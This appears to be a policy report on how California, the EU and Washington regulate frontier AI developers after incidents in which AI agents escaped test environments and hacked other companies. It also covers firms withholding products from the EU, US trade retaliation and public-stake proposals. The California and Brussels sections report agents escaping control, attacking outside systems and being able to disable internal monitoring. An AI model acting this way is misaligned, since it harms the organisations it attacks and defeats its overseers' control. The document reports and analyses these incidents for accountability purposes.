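These events are an imperfect test of how readily each government uses its powers. OpenAI's incident was by far the largest, and the company is based in California. The Commission could enforce the AI Act against model developers only from 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Chinese regulators had no obvious ground for acting against either American company, and spent the summer on a domestic campaign against AI misuse.

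### California sues

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in August. In the same month, a coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, whose attorney general is a Republican, demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls it.

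The state claims under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it tested models with their safeguards removed. It also says OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. Its second claim, under public nuisance law, is that unsafe testing endangers many people and that the danger outweighs the social value of the tests.

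The deception claim looks easier to prove, because a judge would only have to compare what OpenAI said with what it did. The nuisance claim would require the judge to decide how a developer ought to test a model that can hack, and most of the harm it relies on hasn't happened yet. But a nuisance ruling would let the court order OpenAI to remove the danger.

California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would put a judge in San Francisco in charge of part of OpenAI's research, a power that SB 53 gives no Californian official.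 The demand for profits may achieve less, because OpenAI is losing money.

The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted only the 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000. But courts often count violations differently in deception cases. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had charged $1,250 for each misleading communication. OpenAI has many more customers than Johnson & Johnson had for those implants. The appeal ruling came about six years after the state sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016.

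SB 53 has played no visible part in the case. The cover of the state's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance section of the Civil Code, which is consistent with the state's earlier statement that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The state could still invoke the act later through the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which is close to the breach of a published framework that SB 53 penalises.

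Bonta has further leverage over OpenAI through the binding security commitments in their 2025 restructuring agreement, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks that relays *Politico*'s reporting.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction, saying the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong and would keep working with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab had found.

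OpenAI's objection that it is being singled out has some merit, since Bonta has not sued Anthropic or Google. But the allegations against OpenAI are more serious than anything the other two have disclosed, and his office says it is monitoring the rest of the industry. No court has ruled on the allegations or on OpenAI's objection.

Sceptics can point to the subpoena, because OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, apparently kept California's attorney general waiting for seven weeks. But by suing, Bonta gained a judge who can order the company to produce documents and punish it for refusing. The lawsuit also fits poorly with the sceptics' theory. California's budget depends more on AI money than that of almost any other government, yet the state was the first to take a frontier developer to court over the attacks. One reason may be that Californians elect their attorney general, and voters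 are worried about AI. Governments that depend on AI money may be more willing to act when the official who can sue is not responsible for the budget.

### Brussels asks questions

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials said they would decide later whether to follow up formally. On 10 August, rules came into force on how the Commission gets access to models and conducts cases that may end in fines (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

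The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information, almost certainly on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers who received them, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Lawyers at Mondaq give 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out.

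Most of the companies that received questions were not frontier developers. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies were asked about copyright and training data because they had not published the required summary or joined informal talks. Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate safety questions about outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security. Constantin reports from a speech by Henna Virkkunen that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

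The Commission turned to the attacks themselves in October. On 9 October its Scientific Panel of outside experts held a special meeting on models escaping control (European Commission). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

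OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal cases that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not opened a case by 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

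The Commission has asked more questions of more companies than any other regulator, but has not yet accused any of them of a violation. This is about as fast as it moved under the Digital Services Act. The duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, that December. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine within a year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after the case began. If the AI Act cases take as long, any fine will come around the end of 2028, when the models will probably be obsolete.

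Politics could slow these cases further. An EU official, speaking anonymously, said the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The remark matches the sceptics' theory, although one anonymous official does not set policy. Trump has already threatened tariffs over a fine for Google. But in November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking them to use every enforcement step in the act, up to fines and removal from the market.

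The Commission has powers over AI developers, but victims of an attack have less help, because the EU shelved a proposed law that would have made it easier to hold developers liable for harm. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, say this leaves a gap. A company hacked by an escaped model would have to sue under ordinary national law.

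### Washington does little in public

No federal agency is publicly known to have taken action against OpenAI or Anthropic over the July hacks, in which models attacked other companies. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market because someone had found a way around its safeguards.

Part of the explanation is legal. Export controls restrict who can receive a model, so a licence requirement would not have made OpenAI's test environment safer. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intend to break in, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to.

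The Federal Trade Commission has less justification for not acting, because it could bring much the same deception claim as Bonta. It may be investigating without having said so, because it usually keeps investigations confidential. If it isn't, only the California regulator has acted, although both had similar laws and the same facts.

The administration may have left OpenAI and Anthropic alone because officials preferred voluntary commitments. OpenAI's president is a major donor to a campaign network that wants light regulation, but favouritism towards OpenAI would not explain why the administration also left Anthropic alone after fighting it in court for most of the year. In the White House Accord of 29 September, the companies promised to make sure their models don't break into other systems. The hacks therefore did influence federal policy, but no one can enforce the promises.

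### Staff, money and skill

Regulators also need people who can do the work. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 of the AI Office's 145 staff work on enforcement. Pour Demain recommends a minimum of 160 for 2030.

Some reports make the office look better staffed than it is. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 additional people who would start monitoring AI companies, but these posts are only a Commission request for 2027. The New Indian Express put the total at about 125 staff in October, probably because it counted differently.

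The EU AI Office is also short of money. Its 2025 budget was €46.5 million, less than half of what Britain initially gave its AI Security Institute (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). OpenAI earns about €46.5 million every 14 hours. EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, and at least two people left the office for the British institute in 2025. The office had no head of AI safety for its first year and a half (Bertuzzi 2025).

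But the office has more technical skill than might be expected from these numbers. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In 2025 the office invited bids for €9 million of outside help with assessing models (Wired-Gov, *Dispatch from Brussels*). In July 2026 it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

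A small office can probably handle a few large developers if it ignores nearly everything else, which is roughly what Touzet recommends. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gives the opposite advice in Dagens PS, warning officials not to devote all their resources to hacking and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. The office is trying to do both, so its small staff must also read more than 30 companies' replies on copyright.

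In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the Commerce Department. It started small, with Congress allowing up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. It cannot require developers to provide a model, so it depends on agreements with them. But it can work with the National Security Agency, which has expert hackers, classified networks and secure buildings that neither the European Union nor California can match. Of the three governments, the federal government is probably the best equipped to test a dangerous model, but it has the least explicit legal authority to require a test.

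California's Department of Justice has many lawyers but no known laboratory for testing AI. The complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name. They don't need to test GPT-6 to show that OpenAI broke its promises, and they can hire expert witnesses. But much of their case rests on what OpenAI disclosed, including the figure of 80 losses of control and, according to the Associated Press, a report in October that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring.

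A developer that sees its own disclosures quoted in a lawsuit may disclose less next time. Bonta would answer that a subpoena can get the information anyway, but by his own account OpenAI's replies to his subpoenas were nearly useless. The best protection against developers withholding information is a duty to report incidents well short of a catastrophe, which the EU's Code of Practice contains and SB 53 mostly lacks. Whistleblowers may also help. The AI Office has a confidential channel for them, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

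Secure testing facilities may be the scarcest resource. An office that runs a model with advanced hacking abilities has to be able to contain it, which OpenAI failed to do with far more money. The Commission can avoid this problem by testing the model on the developer's own computers through a programming interface. But then the developer can watch the tests, and officials have to trust that the model and its settings are the same ones the company uses internally.

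### How the Commission got access to Mythos

The Commission's attempt to test Anthropic's Mythos shows these limits in practice. On 11 May the Commission said that OpenAI had offered access to its new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not reached the point of discussing access (Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026)). The Decoder identified OpenAI's model as GPT-5.5 Cyber and observed that European regulators depended on companies volunteering.

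Around the same time, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access, if it needed to, once its powers began in August. Anthropic offered the cybersecurity agency access, and in June it agreed to give the Commission access too.

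The US government then imposed export controls in June that covered Commission officials, who are foreign persons. The first relaxation of the controls did not help them. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Mythos after the export orders, and that an official admitted the same thing could happen again.

Since August the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. That power would probably have shortened the talks in the spring, but it would not have helped with the American licence. If the Commerce Department restored the controls while the Commission was demanding a model, an American developer would have to choose between a fine in Europe and criminal penalties at home. It would almost certainly obey Washington, and an EU court might well excuse it. So European officials can test the most dangerous American models only while the American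 government allows it.

### What disobedience costs

The table compares the maximum penalties for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, somewhat more than OpenAI expects for 2026. The last row shows such a company's revenue over 18 days, which is how long the Commerce Department kept its controls on Fable.

| Measure | Maximum cost | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, breach of model duties | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
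| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 to 11 minutes |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | about $1.4 million | 15 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, with no overall limit | Depends on how the court counts |
| Losing all sales for 18 days | $2.5 billion | 18 days |

The last figure is too high for a real shutdown, because a company that loses its best model can still sell its older ones. An 18-day shutdown would cost more than the maximum fine under the AI Act only if it stopped more than about 60% of the company's sales. Anthropic probably lost a much smaller share. Fable was only three days old when it went offline, and Anthropic still reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the half-year that included the shutdown.

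But the table understates how differently these measures would affect a company. The Commerce Department's letter took effect within hours, while a fine under the AI Act would probably come years later. Officials also rarely impose the maximum. If a developer thought it had a one-in-ten chance of a $300 million fine in 2028, its expected cost would be $30 million, or about five hours of revenue. Releasing a new model a month before a rival is worth far more.

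A shutdown also gives customers a reason to leave for good, so a developer could lose more than the sales it misses during the shutdown. The EU could make the same threat because it can order a model off the market, though it has never used this power. For most developers, the risk of losing access to customers is a much stronger reason to obey than any fine in the table, except a very large award under California's Unfair Competition Law.

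### Evidence to watch for

The earliest useful evidence will probably come from the lawsuit in San Francisco. If the judge makes OpenAI hand over its full records of the 80 incidents, Bonta will have got through a lawsuit what he could not get with a subpoena. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would be much stronger evidence, especially if it survived an appeal and an outside expert checked that the company had obeyed. A settlement would be harder to interpret. Its terms would matter more than the amount paid, and a promise to "strengthen safeguards" that nobody checks would support the sceptics.

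In Europe, the best evidence that legal powers turn into action would be a first fine under the AI Act that the EU's courts uphold. It would show that the Commission was willing to confront an American developer despite Trump's threats, and it would probably settle whether the act's research exemption covers models that escape from tests. If the Commission lost in court over that exemption, the problem would be the law, which the EU could amend, rather than officials' willingness to enforce it. Stronger evidence against the EU's power would be the Commission never opening the cases, or dropping them during a trade negotiation.

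The US federal government could provide evidence most quickly, because it needs no new law to send another letter. The sceptics' position would be much harder to defend if the government stopped a model over a danger it was willing to describe publicly, and the developer was a company it had better relations with than it has with Anthropic.

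## Whether developers can leave, hide or be shielded

Even when EU officials are willing to act, they have to enforce their orders against developers that are mostly in California or China. A developer that objects to an order can stop selling in the EU, or keep its staff and money elsewhere and ignore the order. An American developer can also ask the US government to press the EU to withdraw it. Companies have tried all of these, with mixed results.

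### When leaving would pay

A developer gains by staying in a market as long as its profit there exceeds the cost of complying plus the fines it expects to pay. For example, a developer with $50 billion in annual worldwide revenue, 15% of it from the EU, has EU sales of $7.5 billion a year. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company of that size is $1.5 billion, a fifth of those sales.

The profit at stake is the developer's EU sales minus the cost of serving Europeans, which is mostly computing. Training costs don't count, because the developer would train the model anyway. Suppose it keeps half of its EU sales, or $3.75 billion. The cost of compliance is hard to estimate. Steptoe puts the cost of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act to American technology companies at up to $50 billion a year, but this assumes that they spend 2% of their global revenue on compliance. On the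 same assumption, the developer would spend $1 billion. It would still be $1.25 billion a year better off staying, even if the Commission fined it the maximum every year.

The answer changes if the EU is a small part of the business, because the fine depends on worldwide sales. If only 4% of the same developer's revenue came from the EU, its profit there would be $1 billion, and compliance costs alone would use that up. A developer could also be fined under more than one law. The maximum fines under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law total 13% of turnover, or $6.5 billion in this example, though no company has faced fines close to that in one year.

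A developer that left a market would also lose multinational customers to rivals, because those customers want a supplier they can use in every office. Leaving would not cancel fines for past violations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

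No frontier developer has left the EU for good. Holding back a single product is much cheaper, and companies do it often.

### Products withheld or delayed

The nearest thing to a full exit came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority's order. On 12 April the authority listed its conditions for lifting the order, in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* notice. OpenAI had to:

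- explain how ChatGPT uses personal data
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal ground for training on that data, instead of a contract with the user
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to such training and have false statements about them corrected or deleted
- ask users their age, and plan a proper age check by the end of September
- run a publicity campaign in the Italian media

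OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, two days before the deadline, and said it had "addressed or clarified" the authority's concerns (Fortune (2023)). The authority noted that OpenAI had also given some of the new information to users outside Europe (ANSA (2023)). So a regulator in a single country won concessions in four weeks, though the age check and the campaign were still to come.

People could get around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for bypassing blocks rose.

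Since then most companies have launched late in the EU instead of leaving it.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, now Gemini | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video app | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks |
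| OpenAI's Dots agent | September 2026 | December 2026 | 9 weeks |

Regulation explains only part of these gaps, since companies also stagger launches when they lack computing power or need to translate a product. But Google postponed Bard after Ireland's regulator complained of receiving too little information, and Meta paused its plans after the same regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts. OpenAI's Dots reached Britain and Switzerland at the same time as the EU, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), so EU law alone probably did not cause the delay. Only American users of the $20 plan can let the agent pay through ChatGPT's wallet.

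In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act (Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*). The Act requires Apple to let rival assistants use the same phone features as its own assistant. Apple argues that any AI system could then read messages, buy things and control apps without the user watching. The Commission did not accept Apple's proposal for an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, and an 18-month rollout. A Commission spokesman said the Act does not stop Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had not developed a compliant solution (InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026)).

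Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs, which the Act's sharing rule does not cover. This suggests the rule is what keeps it off iPhones in Europe, though it doesn't show whether Apple is protecting its users or its control of the iPhone. Apple loses little by waiting, because people who already own iPhones are unlikely to switch over one missing feature. A developer that sells only AI would lose customers much faster.

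Meta launched its Muse agent only in the United States in September, according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US*. It launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, after talking to the data protection and competition regulators. Meta changed some of its terms and agreed to voluntary monitoring, The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports. Muse does not appear to have reached the EU yet. If Meta keeps launching in Britain first, the EU will have some reason to worry that its rules are keeping good products from Europeans.

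American developers are almost entirely absent from China, but not simply because they chose to avoid its rules. China blocks ChatGPT and requires a filing for public chatbots. OpenAI cut off Chinese software developers in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Apple, which sells many phones in China, has instead sought approval. It said in June that Siri AI would also be unavailable there while it worked through regulatory requirements (Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*), and a month later it completed a Chinese filing for AI on its phones. OpenAI and Anthropic have become enormous without China, so a developer can survive the loss of a very large market, although they never had much revenue there to lose.

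### Companies with nothing to seize

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search tool for the police. It is the best example of a company ignoring European fines, though it isn't a frontier developer. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of them.

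Clearview told the Dutch authority that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. So far the Dutch have been unable to enforce it. American courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties, a rule the US Supreme Court stated as early as 1825. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could be arrested in Europe if prosecutors take up the case.

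People in the United States recovered more from Clearview. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of claims under Illinois's biometric data law. Clearview could not afford to pay cash, so the settlement gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company.

Most American frontier developers are easier to reach than Clearview. They have offices in Europe and business customers there who pay them every month, so a government could seize property or intercept payments. DeepSeek, which told Italian officials that European law did not apply to it, is closer to Clearview's position.

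Officials outside Italy also acted against DeepSeek's app. South Korea suspended new downloads in February 2025, but existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, revised its privacy policy and returned to the app stores in April. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which required them to review the complaint but left the decision to them. These measures all depended more on American app stores than on any power over DeepSeek.

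DeepSeek has sometimes cooperated even in Italy. In January 2026 the country's competition authority closed a separate case after the company agreed to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. DeepSeek may have decided that Europe was worth some effort after all, or the request may have been easy to meet.

A Rome court annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine in Italy because the company had an EU base in Ireland. Italy's data protection authority had imposed the fine in November 2024 over the original ChatGPT launch. But OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognised it as the company's EU base in February 2024. Under EU data protection law, a company with an EU base answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is based. The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the case should have moved to Ireland, according to ADVANT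 Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and Ireland can still take up the allegations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final enforcement action on generative AI under that law.

Every national authority could bring its own case against a company without an EU base. A company with a base deals with one lead regulator instead, but has assets there that the regulator can seize. The AI Act avoids this problem for frontier models because the AI Office supervises all of them, wherever their developers have offices.

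### Models that anyone can download

Even a willing developer has little chance of recalling an open-weight model. When the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to websites that helped people download them, but copies kept circulating.

Regulators can still act against the companies that host or use a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter. This is more memory than 40 of the best gaming graphics cards have, so almost everyone who uses the full model rents it from a cloud company. Regulators can put pressure on cloud companies because they have offices, bank accounts and other business to protect. Small models are harder to regulate because they run on a laptop, and developers keep finding ways to put last year's abilities into a smaller model.

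Acting against a company's own app may also have little effect on its model. Within days of Italy's order against DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon were offering its R1 model from their own data centres. This resolved the Italians' concern, since the data no longer went to China, but it would not stop a model from helping someone write a computer virus if it could do so.

Some developers try to exclude Europe through their licences. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 don't allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use the models that can process images, though Europeans can use products that other companies build with them. Tencent has published several models under licences that do not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. These licences don't stop anyone from downloading a model, but they can shift legal duties to others. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer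 has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there counts as the model's provider. A start-up in Lyon that did this with a Tencent model could owe the duties Tencent had avoided, and it probably couldn't document how Tencent had trained the model.

### Washington's retaliation

The Trump administration objects to European digital laws because most of the companies they affect are American. In February 2025 the president told trade officials to scrutinise the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. That summer the United States and the EU agreed a trade deal that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to charge American companies for using its telephone networks, but insisted that it had not traded away its laws.

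The brief truce ended in August 2025, when Trump threatened to raise tariffs on countries that tax or regulate American technology companies and to limit exports of American chips to them. A Commission spokeswoman replied that regulating activity on its territory was the EU's "sovereign right" (Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025)). Chip limits would severely threaten Europe, which makes almost no AI chips of its own.

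Eleven days after the Commission fined Elon Musk's X in December 2025, American trade officials threatened to retaliate and named European companies that might suffer, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral (Fortune, 2025). On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, among them Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four ran groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

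The next clash was over Google, which the Commission fined €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July 2026. Of this, €460 million was for favouring its own shopping, hotel and travel services in search results, and €430 million was for restricting app makers who wanted to tell customers about cheaper offers outside its Play Store. Trump responded the next day by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), and promising an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices. He said the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

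Trump had made much the same threat in September 2025, after the EU fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. This time he also had weaker tools. The Supreme Court had struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026, and a new Section 301 investigation would take months, according to Mason in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*. He still hadn't opened one four months later, when Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans*, an opinion piece of 28 November 2026, urged him to begin.

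In September the US Justice Department also applied to the EU's General Court to support X's appeal against its fine. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that the department accused the Commission of regulating American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That description fits Clearview better than X, which has its European head office in Dublin and millions of European users.

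Tariffs could hurt Europe far more than lawsuits. On 25 November American trade officials proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods over excess factory capacity, with 20% as an alternative if they judge that talks or existing commitments are unsatisfactory (The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026)). The commitments in the 2025 deal include digital ones, though the case itself isn't about digital rules. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Raising the tariff from 15% to 20% on all of them would add roughly €26 billion a year, about 30 times the Google fine. The real figure would be lower, because some goods would be exempt and trade would shrink. American importers would pay the tariff at the border, but European car and machinery makers would lose sales and complain to the governments that the Commission depends on.

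Washington's complaint that EU rules discriminate against American companies has some basis. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from an American think tank, argues that the Digital Markets Act singles out American companies, though it recommends using Section 301 only as a last resort. Five of the first seven gatekeepers were American. Some European politicians have made the accusation easier to make. In September Benjamin Haddad, France's Europe minister, called €4.6 billion in Google fines "a new source of revenue" that should lower member states' payments to the EU budget, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Ambasadorul SUA avertizează UE cu privire la ”represalii devastatoare*. But Ireland's data protection regulator has also fined the Chinese-owned TikTok €345 million and €530 million, as even the strongly pro-Trump RedState's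 *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026) acknowledges.

### Whether Brussels gave way

The Google case took 28 months from opening to fine. The Commission announced its preliminary findings in March 2025 and gave Google extra time in 2026 to improve its proposals (IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026)). Officials reportedly delayed the decision because they feared Trump's reaction (Kirkwood's *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (2026)). EU officials denied this, and the head of the Commission's competition department, Anthony Whelan, told the *Financial Times* in September that he had no drawer full of indefinitely postponed cases against American companies.

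In early September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner delayed a fine on Google over its advertising business, reportedly because of tariff talks. The Commission still imposed the fine a few days later, and at €2.95 billion it is one of the Commission's largest competition fines.

The July fine was far below the legal maximum. Google's parent, Alphabet, has annual sales of more than €300 billion, so the 10% ceiling was above €30 billion. Political caution could explain the gap. The Commission could also have taken into account that the Act had bound Google only since March 2024, and that Google had already begun changing its search pages, which the Commission called "substantial progress". The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) predicted that the company would avoid further fines because of those changes.

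The order that came with the fine matters more than the money. It gave Google 60 days to end both practices or face further penalties (Taştan Sevinç (2026), in *EU Commission fines Google $1.02B over Digital Markets Act breaches*). In September Google changed how it displays search results so that they would no longer favour its own services, the German trade site etailment reported. It decided to comply even though Trump had promised a reversal, which hasn't happened.

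### Who sets the terms

The EU may still set terms for American companies. It fined X, Apple, Meta and Google while Washington was threatening it, and none of the companies left. But it may do so only as far as Washington tolerates, which would explain the long delays, the modest fines and the lack of any formal AI Act case against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December.

The first reading fits the record on ordinary digital rules better. American pressure has probably affected when the Commission acts and perhaps how much it fines, but the Commission is not known to have dropped an order because of a threat. Many European governments became less wary of a clash after the Republicans lost Congress in November, according to a *Politico* report summarised in Chapman's *'Tide is turning'*. "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" one diplomat asked. That article was mainly about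 a proposed digital levy, on which governments are still divided.

Frontier AI may turn out differently because the administration treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security, which Google's search rankings are not. It can also withhold things the EU needs, such as chips and access to the most dangerous models. The Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing models, etailment reports, but it would still need an American licence if export controls returned. Aslak Berg of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, warned in July that Washington was making access to its market depend on how other countries regulate and tax, a precedent the EU "cannot accept" (Benzinga's *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat* (2026)). The EU has long used the same method, but with foreign companies rather than governments.

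The Commission's actions over the next few weeks will partly test these readings. Bloomberg warned that the Commission's planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions with Washington. American officials will take comments on the new tariffs until 5 January and start hearings on 25 January. If the Commission opens the cases before Washington has chosen between 15% and 20%, it will visibly risk the higher rate. Waiting until the tariffs are final would support the second reading, although its officials could say that they needed more time to read the companies' replies.

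An order to withdraw an American model from the EU, or to change how its developer secures it, would provide much stronger evidence if Washington objected and threatened specific penalties. The Commission would have to decide whether to keep the order in force once the tariffs or chip limits took effect. If it did, the developer would have to choose between obeying and giving up its European sales. If the developer obeyed, the EU's market would have proved stronger than American protection. If it gave up the market, the sums at the start of this section must have left something out, most likely its reluctance to let a foreign government decide how it builds its models. If the Commission instead suspended the order in exchange for a trade concession, the second reading would be right about the cases that matter most.

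## Proposals for the public to own part of the AI companies

Export controls, safety laws and fines can change how frontier developers behave, but they leave nearly all the wealth with the companies' shareholders. Making the public a shareholder too is one way to spread it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman all spoke in favour of this, though Sanders wanted a share ten times as large as Altman did.

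### Why shares instead of cash

A profit tax would raise nothing from a loss-making company such as OpenAI. Yet investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), and it later sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both valuations are guesses about profits that may be many years away. A government with a 5% stake would have held shares worth $43 billion at the lower valuation, long before OpenAI paid any tax on its profits.

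Issuing new shares to a public fund also takes no cash from the developer, which can still spend all its money on chips and staff, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller fraction of the company. Nobody has to predict how AI will turn out, because the value of a 5% stake grows with the company and falls to nothing if it goes bankrupt. A profit tax also adjusts to how well the company does, but companies can move profits to low-tax countries more easily than they can get rid of a shareholder.

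Owners can also have a say in how a company is run. When Bernie Sanders announced his bill, he argued that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A public fund with seats on a developer's board could vote against a risky release, but only if the fund's shares carry votes.

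### Sanders's 50% levy

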